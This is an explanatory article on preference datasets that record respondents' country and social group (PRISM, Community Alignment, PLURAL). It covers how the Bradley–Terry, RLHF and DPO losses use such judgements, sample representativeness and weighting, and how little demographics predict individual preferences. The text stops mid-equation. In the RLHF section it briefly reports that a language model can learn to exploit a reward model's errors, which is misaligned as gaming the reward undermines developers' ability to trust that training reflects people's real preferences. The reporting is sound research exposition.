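# Preference datasets that record country and social group, and their use in aligning language models

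## How human preferences train a language model

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, alternative model answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers use these datasets to fine-tune the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before fine-tuning, a model goes through a longer phase called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of web text. A pretrained model is fluent and knows many facts, but it is not much use as an assistant. Lambert's (2026) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained model that was given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had also been fine-tuned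 answered in two sentences.

For the first datasets, a few dozen contractors made the judgements used in that later training, and the published data left out who had made which judgement. Newer datasets keep that information. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presented PRISM, which links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Others, including Community Alignment and PLURAL, also record where their respondents come from. Following one judgement through the training process helps show why it matters who made it.

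### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone and asks whether to take her in. The model produces two candidate responses. Response A opens with the strain on the user's job and marriage and describes good care homes. Response B opens with what children owe their parents and explains how to adapt a house. A respondent reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response become one entry in the dataset. The respondent can choose only between the responses the model offers, and current models tend to produce similar ones.

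Anthropic collected roughly 160,000 such comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, so a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

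InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used rankings instead. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers have published about their methods. Each ranking is then split into pairs, with four responses giving six pairs and nine giving thirty-six, minus any ties.

To learn from pairs, developers need a rule that connects a choice to a score. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who proposed it in 1952:

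$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a respondent prefers response $A$ to response $B$ for the prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,A)$ measures how good $A$ is as an answer to $x$, and $r(x,B)$ does the same for $B$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal, 0.73 if $A$'s reward is one point higher, and 0.88 if it is two points higher. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

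Nobody observes the rewards themselves, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of text. For each comparison in the dataset, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $r_\theta$ for its estimate of the reward, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. A reward model that puts the chosen response two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13; one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. Averaged over many thousands of comparisons, the loss pushes the estimates towards whatever the respondents tended to pick.

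The reward model then stands in for the respondents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $y$ is an answer it writes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues tested for this by training separate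 reward models on two halves of their data and optimising against only one of them. The scores from both reward models rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

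$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen copy writes the same response. The second fraction is the same ratio for the rejected response. $\beta$ again controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over the comparisons in the dataset. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline.

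Developers no longer rely on human preferences alone. Lambert lists training on preferences as the second of three stages, after training on example answers and before a newer kind of reinforcement learning for problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers also have models generate some of the comparisons. But no program can check an answer about the user's mother, so developers still need somebody's preferences, or a written set of principles, to judge answers of that sort.

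### Where the respondent drops out

Neither loss includes a variable for who made the choice. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in one country prefer response A to response B, but only 20 per cent do in another. If 90 per cent of the respondents come from the first country, 74 per cent of the comparisons favour A. The best-fitting reward gap between the responses is then $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about one point, for every user.

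Optimisation then makes matters worse for the second country. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the odds of the model writing A rather than B are the frozen copy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the multiplier is about 35,000. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would all but cease to give B, even though a quarter of the respondents chose it. (The figures are invented, and real training stops short of the exact solution, but it pulls in the same direction.)

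So a great deal hangs on who the respondents are, and in the early datasets they were few. Bai and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two marketplaces for online work, and roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data. The Mechanical Turk workers all lived in the United States. The researchers had tried workers from other countries and judged their data considerably worse, though on spot checks and not in a systematic study. Kirk and colleagues, who compiled the demographics of early feedback studies, give figures for 28 respondents from the group that did most of this work: 68 per cent were white and none was older than 54. (Another Anthropic study, by Ganguli and colleagues on provoking models into harmful output, accounts for the larger figure of 115 in the same compilation.)

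Bai and colleagues also gave these few people unusual freedom to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that a variety of judgements would make up for the lack of rules. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, but there is no way to tell from the data how much comes from each. The team surveyed its workers' demographics anonymously, which protected the workers but meant that nobody could later connect a comparison with the age or ethnicity of the person who made it.

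OpenAI's pool of 40 contractors for InstructGPT was more international. Of the 19 whose demographics Kirk and colleagues report, 22 per cent lived in the Philippines, 22 per cent in Bangladesh and 17 per cent in the United States. But OpenAI chose labellers partly for how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content matched its own researchers' judgements. The company acknowledged that the model followed the preferences of a specific group "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

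Since then developers have disclosed less. Chalkidis checked the public documents of six model families from five companies, covering releases up to August 2025, against ten questions. The documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about who the annotators were. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several "data work platforms" that manage the workers. Google's first Gemini report mentions attention to gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, but does not make clear whether these included collecting preferences. Companies may well know more about their annotators than they publish, so the audit shows what they disclose and is only indirect evidence of who their annotators are.

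Public datasets also tend to keep only one judgement per comparison, which hides differences between annotators. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that the major datasets either had a single annotator for each item or merged several annotators' labels into one. Where separate labels survive, they often conflict. *Position* cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. HelpSteer2 first appeared with only the average of five annotators' scores, and its makers later released the individual scores. Individual labels show that annotators disagree, but researchers also need the annotators' profiles to find out whether the disagreement follows country, religion or age.

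### Comparing models with survey answers

Two studies in 2023 compared language models' answers with people's responses to opinion surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from American opinion polls and found that models' answers differed substantially from those of many demographic groups in the United States, even when the prompt told the model which group to represent. Durmus and colleagues then built GlobalOpinionQA from international surveys and found that, by default, a model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

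The models in both studies are long out of date, but the method has spread. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort 29 works by the goal they set for a model and whose opinions they measure it against. The most common combination is the one used in GlobalOpinionQA, where the goal is to match the spread of answers within a country. They also warn against reading too much into a good match. A model may reproduce a country's dominant view but miss the dissent within it, or, when given a group's name, exaggerate differences that its members' own answers do not support.

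OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are opinion benchmarks that put survey questions to a model and score how close its answers come to people's. In a values survey, such as the World Values Survey, interviewers ask people in many countries about moral, religious and political matters, for instance whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and record the answers along with details such as age and religion. A preference dataset with respondent profiles instead contains people's reactions to text that models wrote. Someone who tells an interviewer that children owe their parents care may still choose response A about the user's mother because it is kinder or better written, which the survey answer alone would not have predicted.

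*The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at the company Cohere, is about safety training in six languages. Its data are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Human annotators marked each prompt as harmful globally or only in a local context. Despite its name, the paper is unrelated to the PRISM dataset.

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to serve people whose values differ, rather than one average user. Researchers usually distinguish three forms of it.

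Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of views that a society finds acceptable, means presenting a range of reasonable views. A model of this kind would tell the user both what speaks for a care home and what speaks for taking her mother in. Steerable pluralism means that a model can adopt a chosen view and keep to it faithfully: told that the user puts family duty first, it reasons from there. Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers vary as a population's do. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

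$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $P_H$ is the share of people who give that answer, and $g$ is the group in question. If 70 per cent of a country favours taking the mother in, the model should say so about 70 per cent of the time.

A model that achieves one form does not necessarily achieve the others. A model that lists every view does not show how common each one is. A model that gives answers in the same proportions as a country's population still gives each user a single answer, which may be wrong for that user. More varied answers are also not always better, because when a population largely agrees, a model that matches it will mostly give one answer.

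Any claim that a model matches human preferences also needs to specify the population, because the choice of population can change the conclusion. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other favour an option, and the model reverses these figures. Over the whole population, the people and the model both come out at 50 per cent, but within each group the model is off by 60 percentage points. Researchers cannot detect this kind of error with a dataset that does not record each respondent's group.

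## Who is asked, and how far a sample speaks for a country

Recording each respondent's group lets researchers compare groups, but the respondents may not be typical of their groups. A dataset may correctly label nine people as Indian and still support no conclusion about India. How well a sample represents a country depends on how the researchers recruited it. Papers on preference datasets describe their samples as diverse, balanced or representative, and each of these terms supports a different conclusion.

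### Diverse, balanced and representative samples

A diverse sample contains people from many groups, in whatever numbers they happened to join. It can show that a preference exists in a group, but not how common it is. If three of the nine Indians in a sample dislike an answer, this shows only that some Indians dislike it.

For a balanced sample, researchers set quotas in advance, such as 50 men and 50 women, and stop admitting men once they have 50. Quotas keep a large group from outnumbering a small one, which helps when comparing the two, but they need not match the makeup of any real population. A study with 100 people from New Zealand and 100 from India is balanced by country, but India has more than 250 times as many inhabitants, so the average over all 200 participants does not represent the two countries' combined population.

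A representative sample matches a population's known make-up on named traits. Only this kind can support a claim such as "55 per cent of Americans prefer response A", and even then there is a proviso. Divide the population into groups, and let $W_h$ be group $h$'s share of the population and $\mu_h$ the proportion of that group who prefer the response. Let $w_h$ be the group's share of the sample and $m_h$ the proportion of its respondents who prefer the response. The sample's error is then

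$$\sum_h w_h m_h - \sum_h W_h \mu_h = \sum_h (w_h - W_h)\, m_h + \sum_h W_h\, (m_h - \mu_h)$$

The first sum on the right is the error from having the groups in the wrong proportions, which matching removes. The second is the error from respondents who differ from the rest of their own group, which matching does not correct. Part of this second error is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows, but the rest remains however large the sample is. For example, seventy-year-olds who do paid studies on a laptop probably differ from other seventy-year-olds, and recruiting ten times as many of them would not remove that difference.

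Calling a sample "representative" means little without saying which traits it was matched on. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) made this point in a footnote to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta paper that introduced Community Alignment. They described part of their sample as "balanced" on age, gender and ethnicity, the same traits as the samples that PRISM's makers call "representative". They chose the weaker word because they had also commissioned a survey of 15,000 people from the polling company YouGov, which matched respondents on education and region as well.

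### Repairing a sample with weights

Researchers can correct for a sample with the wrong proportions after collecting the data. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities and half in the countryside, but 80 of 100 respondents are urban and 20 are rural. If 40 per cent of the urban respondents and 60 per cent of the rural ones like an answer, that makes 32 plus 12 people, or 44 per cent of the sample. Giving each group half the weight, to match the population, raises the figure to 50 per cent.

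To correct this, the researchers give each respondent a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. An urban respondent counts for $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ of a person and a rural one for $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{32 \times 0.625 + 12 \times 2.5}{100} = \frac{20 + 30}{100} = 50\%$$

The correction costs precision, because the result now leans heavily on 20 people. A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size:

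$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{156.25} = 64$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. The researchers paid 100 people, but their weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 64 people, with 32 recruited from the cities and 32 from the countryside. The margin of error rises from about 10 percentage points to about 12. A developer can use the same weights in training by multiplying each comparison's loss by the weight of the person who made it.

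Weighting corrects only the first sum in the error formula. Suppose the 20 rural respondents all have fast broadband, and 75 per cent of all rural people like the answer. The true figure for the country is then 57.5 per cent, but the weighted estimate is still 50 per cent. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no respondents, such as people who belong to no online panel.

### How PRISM found its participants

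PRISM's 1,500 participants came from Prolific, which runs an online panel. They filled in a survey about themselves, and most then held up to six conversations with chat models and rated the answers. The work took 70 minutes on average, paid £9 an hour and could not be done on a phone. Kirk and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers who, according to their Prolific profiles, lived in the country where they were born, because they did not want expatriates to represent a country.

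About 100,000 people on Prolific passed both filters, and about 70 per cent of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 people who passed in Africa were in South Africa. A first-come, first-served study would have reproduced that pattern, so the researchers split recruitment into 33 studies with separate quotas. Two studies recruited the American and British samples, 30 covered one other country each, and one pooled the few eligible people in Asia. The researchers spread places across world regions and offered each country at most 100, except the United States and the United Kingdom. They balanced 25 of the studies by gender.

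For the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers bought "representative samples" from Prolific, which fills places to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered these samples only for those two countries and required at least 300 people in each. The researchers ended up with 386 Americans and 341 Britons, partly because two cyberattacks on their website interrupted participants. Prolific gave the interrupted participants' places to others, but the first group came back to finish, and the researchers paid and kept everyone.

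Kirk and colleagues checked both samples against the census and found them only roughly representative. Prolific matches its samples to a simplified census and does not match combinations of traits, so a sample can have the right shares of women and of Black people but hardly any Black women. Prolific also reassigns places that fill too slowly, such as those for people over 65, to other groups.

The researchers tried to fix this by resampling to match the census proportions for each combination of age, ethnicity and gender. Small numbers prevented an exact match. One group's quota was 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. The researchers also had to leave out non-binary participants because the census figures had no category for them. The rebalanced samples contain 243 Britons and 230 Americans, and group shares are now within about seven percentage points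 of the census. The British sample still has too few people over 65, and the American one too many white participants. Discarding people to match three traits also leaves a smaller sample, which is more likely to differ from the population on unmatched traits such as income or politics.

### Where the participants come from

Kirk and colleagues describe PRISM as covering 75 countries, counted by where participants were born. At the time of the study, participants lived in 38 countries. The numbers differ because 179 people lived outside their country of birth. The study's filter was meant to exclude expatriates but missed these people, perhaps because their Prolific profiles were out of date, and the researchers kept them. No participant lived in about 40 of the birth countries, including Nigeria, where 19 participants were born, and India, where nine were born. Twenty-three countries, including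 Brazil and Kenya, contributed one person each.

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | |
| Europe without the UK | 313 | Spain (19); no other country above 17 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91), Nigeria (19) |
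| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
| Canada | 50 | |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
| Rest of Oceania | 1 | Tonga (1) |
| Not stated | 3 | |

In PRISM, a result for "the Middle East" is a result for Israel, and one for "Africa" is mostly about South Africa. No participants reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, which are six of the world's seven most populous countries. A quarter of participants lived in the United States, the other country in the top seven.

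Participants are alike in other ways too. About 65 per cent are white, 59 per cent have a university degree and 59 per cent speak English as their first language. Half are under 35. Half have no religion, and only 31 people, or 2 per cent, are Muslim. Part of this skew comes from the census samples, which researchers can drop or shrink. But the other participants came through the same panel and the same English-language filter, and 99 per cent of the text in the dataset is in English. PRISM is still much more varied than the earlier pools of a few dozen contractors. It is a diverse sample that contains two roughly representative ones, for the United States and the United Kingdom, and it cannot show how common a preference is in other countries.

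### Three datasets compared

Community Alignment and PLURAL cover fewer countries than PRISM but have more people in most of them.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 |
| Countries | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | 5 | 20 |
| Recruited through | Prolific's online panel | A data-labelling platform | An existing face-to-face values survey |
| Matched or balanced part | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, across all 5 countries | All 2,000, with 100 per country |
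| Traits | Age, ethnicity, gender | Age, ethnicity, gender | Sex, age, education |
| What people judged | Model answers (68,371 ratings) | Model answers (233,319 comparisons) | Survey questions only; models wrote about 500,000 comparisons from their replies |

The best dataset depends on the question. PRISM is close to useless for learning what Indians prefer. Community Alignment has a balanced group of Indian annotators who compared real answers, many of them in languages other than English. But these annotators label data for a living or on the side, and were paid at a rate that depended on their country and education. PLURAL's 100 Indians are the most typical of the three groups because they come from the Integrated Values Survey, which uses national samples and in-person interviews. But they never saw a chat model's answer, so PLURAL contains a language model's guess at which answer each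 of them would have liked.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, explain how they settled on 100 people per country. They divided each population into 24 cells, by sex, four age bands and three levels of education. Then they simulated 10,000 samples of each candidate size and measured how far each sample's mix of cells departed from the national one, using the total variation distance:

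$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_h |w_h - W_h|$$

A distance of 0.05 means that moving 5 per cent of the sample to other cells would make the match exact. With 100 people, the distance stayed below 0.05 in at least 99 per cent of simulations for every country in the survey. But the test covers only the first sum in the error formula. Even if the mix of 100 people matches the country exactly, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about ten percentage points. With 24 cells, each has about four people, too few to learn much about, for example, Brazilian women over 60 who left school early.

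The choice of traits to match on deserves as much attention as the number of people sampled. Agarwal and colleagues found that sex, age and education together accounted for substantially more of the differences in people's survey answers than sex and age alone. PRISM and Community Alignment do not match on education. If education also affects which answers people like from a chat model, PRISM's American and British samples could have the right mix of ages, ethnicities and genders and still lean towards the tastes of graduates.

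### Letting a few people choose for everyone

A skewed sample would do little harm if people broadly agreed on which models were good. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting small panels choose one of the 21 models in PRISM for everyone else. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then worked out how satisfied other people would be if that were the only model available.

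They formed seven kinds of panel. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a country's representative sample. The other three were draws of 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. For each kind, they repeated the draw many times and measured satisfaction in the whole sample, and separately among people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45.

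They measured satisfaction, which they call welfare, in two ways. One is the average rating, from 1 to 100, that people in the group gave the chosen model. The other is how often those people rated it highest among the models, usually four, that answered their opening message. Ratings are hard to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 85. The second measure avoids this problem because it uses only each person's own ordering of the models.

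Because every kind of panel yields a whole spread of outcomes, the researchers compared the spreads by first-order stochastic dominance. Let $F_A(t)$ be the proportion of draws in which panels of kind $A$ produce welfare of $t$ or less. Panels of kind $A$ dominate those of kind $B$ if

$$F_A(t) \le F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, panels of kind $A$ are at least as likely to exceed any given level of satisfaction. A higher average alone is not enough to meet this standard.

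Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that others liked less, and larger random panels appeared to dominate smaller ones. This is partly because the average participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models, so in a panel of ten, each model's score was based on about seven people's ratings.

Narrow panels tended to choose badly for the people they left out. In the American sample, the choices made by panels of 100 men left the whole sample less satisfied than those made by random panels of 100. Kirk and colleagues give sex and ethnicity as examples of this pattern but do not single out a result for the panels aged 45 and over.

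The all-white panels appeared to do better than random panels of the same size when judged by average satisfaction across the whole American sample, but people who were not white were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this loss. If satisfaction rises by two points for 80 per cent of people and falls by five points for the other 20 per cent, the average still rises by 0.6 points. The all-white panels probably scored higher on average because white people are the majority, and a panel of 100 white people measures the majority's preferences with less noise than a mixed panel of 100. The American sample also over-represents white people, which tilts the average in their favour.

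Even the most popular model was not most people's first choice. In the United States, the model that did best on the second measure was people's top choice 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others. That made it a clear favourite, since chance would give 25 per cent, but its share could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Some people who preferred another model may have preferred it only slightly and been content with the winner. The 45 per cent is therefore stronger evidence that tastes differ than that a single model would leave most people dissatisfied.

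The models date from November and December 2023 and include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The researchers asked all of them to answer in 50 words or fewer, but the answers averaged 89. The models' ranking and the margins between them are now only of historical interest. Small panels are noisy for statistical reasons, whichever models they compare. The harm a narrow panel does to people outside it depends on how much the available models differ, so it could be smaller or larger today. The panels also chose among finished models, and the researchers did not train a model on a narrow panel's preferences. Such training can amplify a majority's taste well beyond its share of the data.

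The researchers ran the analysis for the United States and the United Kingdom because those were the only countries where they had samples matched to a census. Both countries are rich and mostly English-speaking, and the analysis compared groups within each country. The experiment did not test what happens when people in one country choose for people in another, which is the situation most users of chat models are in. PRISM could not be used to test this for Nigeria or Bangladesh, because none of its participants lived there.

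## How much a person's group says about their preferences

Even with a representative sample of Nigerians, researchers would still have to find out how nationality relates to what a person wants from a chat model. Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that groups differ on average, for instance that Nigerians as a whole like a certain answer more than Danes do. The second is that membership predicts an individual's preferences, so that knowing a user's nationality lets someone guess what the user wants. The third is that membership causes the preference, so that the same person would want something else if raised in another country. A difference in averages is the easiest to establish, but it may allow only a very poor guess about an individual, and it does not show what caused the difference.

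### Two countries, ten points apart

Suppose researchers ask people in two countries of equal size how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that adult children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. The average is 60 in the first country and 50 in the second. Within each country the standard deviation is 20, so about two-thirds of people fall within 20 points of their country's average. The variance (the standard deviation squared) across everyone has a part between countries and a part within them:

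$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}} = 5^2 + 20^2 = 425$$

Each country's average differs from the overall average of 55 by 5, so country explains $25/425$, or about 6 per cent, of the variance. The other 94 per cent comes from differences between people in the same country.

Now pick one person at random from each country. If the answers follow a bell curve, the probability that the person from the first country scores higher is

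$$\Phi\left(\frac{60-50}{\sqrt{20^2+20^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.35) \approx 64\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A coin toss would give 50 per cent. With 100 people from each country, though, the first country's average would be higher more than 99.9 per cent of the time, because individual differences largely cancel out.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a figure for their group, such as concluding from the average of 60 that a particular person in the first country believes children owe their parents a home. The opposite mistake is to conclude from the 6 per cent that the countries hardly differ. The ten-point difference matters to a developer who has to choose one default answer for each country.

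In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographic groups help predict how each annotator rates the toxicity of comments. They took a model that learns each annotator's habits separately and added components shared by all annotators with the same demographic attribute. The additions did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

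### What people ask about

PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, so Kirk and colleagues could test whether identity predicts what people discuss with a model. They asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Software grouped about 70 per cent of the 8,011 opening messages by meaning into 22 topics, from recipes to abortion. For each topic, the researchers used a regression to estimate how the probability of someone raising it varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, holding the type of conversation constant.

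Of the 638 demographic effects estimated, 73 (11 per cent) were significant at the 1 per cent level, whereas chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than people under 25 did, and people from almost every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

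These effects are real but small. On average, the regressions explained 3 per cent of the variance, including the part due to conversation type. This figure understates the effect of identity because each topic is rare. If half of all people raised a topic in 3 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 1 per cent, group membership would explain only 0.5 per cent of the variance, even though the first half would be three times as likely to raise the topic.

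It is harder to tell why groups differ. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to raise the Israel–Palestine conflict, but nearly all of them came from Israel and 57 per cent described themselves as Jewish. Kirk and colleagues note that nationality, ethnicity or religion could explain the difference. They also collected the data in November and December 2023, during the war in Gaza, and the same people might have raised other topics a year earlier.

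People with different backgrounds often asked the same questions. The researchers found 273 clusters of nearly identical messages, which averaged just under four messages each and together made up about an eighth of all messages. In 84 per cent of the clusters, the people were at least as mixed in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as a random draw of the same size. Clusters of three or four people pass this test easily, so the bigger clusters are better evidence. For example, fourteen people asked whether God exists; half were religious, and they came from every region. Some questions were specific to a region, such as those about American gun laws and Scottish independence.

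People also disagreed about identical answers. In 40 cases, at least two participants sent the same message, received the same answer and rated it. The highest and lowest ratings in each case were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who wrote "hello" and got the same one-line offer of help gave it ratings from 21 to 100.

Participants gave their ratings by moving a slider on the screen, so some of that 35-point gap could come from accidental mouse movements. PRISM allows a rough check, because in 44 cases one person rated identical answers to the same message, and those ratings differed by only 6 points on average. But the identical answers appeared together, which made them easy to rate consistently, and many of the 40 shared cases were greetings. Some of the gap may also come from people using the scale differently.

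### Which models people prefer

Kirk and colleagues also ranked PRISM's 21 models, both overall and within groups. They used 1,246 participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, so that a model would not gain from being tested mainly on easy subjects. When four models answer an opening message, each pair of models is a contest, which makes six contests. A model wins if its rating is more than five points higher than the other's, and a smaller gap counts as a win for both.

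The ranking method, Pairwise Rank Centrality, imagines a walker moving between models. Standing at model $i$, the walker picks one of the other 20 at random, say $j$, and moves there with probability $w_{ij}$, the proportion of contests between the two that $j$ won. Otherwise the walker stays put. In symbols,

$$P_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{20} \;\; (i \neq j), \qquad \pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ in one step and $\pi_j$ is the share of time the walker spends at $j$ in the long run. That share is the model's score. With only two models, one of which won 60 per cent of their contests, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.4. If every contest followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, each score would be proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the model's reward. Unlike the Elo ratings familiar from chess, the scores do not depend on the order of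 the contests.

The ranking was very noisy in small samples. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the scores were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. In samples that small, each pair of models was compared only about 14 times, versus 168 times in the full data. A win rate based on 14 comparisons has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points.

This noise makes the regional results hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But PRISM has so few participants from either region that random variation could account for much of both changes. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a smaller change but a more reliable one because the American sample is several times larger.

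Topic also changed the ranking. Zephyr 7B, another small open model, did well in conversations about controversial matters and worse in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A model could therefore rank lower in one region because people there raise subjects it handles badly, even if people in every region prefer the same kinds of answers. Balancing the three types of conversation reduces this problem, but topics can still differ within each type.

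Ratings also depended on the answers themselves. A refusal lowered an answer's rating by about nine points, nearly as much as the gap between the two invented countries. Refusals, length, formatting and stock phrases together explained only about 6 per cent of the variance in ratings.

### Predicting one person's judgement

In PRISM, two people seldom rated the same answer, but in DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, large and varied groups of people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed DICES alongside two datasets of offensiveness ratings, D3CODE and POPQUORN, in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. DICES averages 81 ratings per item, D3CODE 33 and POPQUORN nine.

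They found that no single demographic trait explained more than 1.7 per cent of the variation among annotators judging the same item in DICES, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN or 6.2 per cent in D3CODE. Even the highest figure is about the same as in the invented example. Overall, pairs of annotators agreed between 63 and 71 per cent of the time, and belonging to the same demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

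Wang and colleagues then had language models predict whether an annotator would find a text offensive, with and without that annotator's profile. The profile made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. Models that relied on prompting alone scored 58.7 per cent without it and 58.9 per cent with it, where guessing would score 50 per cent. But when the researchers averaged the predictions to estimate the share of annotators who would take offence, including the profiles reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132.

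Their explanation is the one that makes the averages of 100 people so reliable. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average judgement of $n$ annotators, $\bar{\hat{y}}$ the model's average prediction, and $\bar{p}$ the average that the text and the annotators' demographics would lead one to expect. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{p})^2\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

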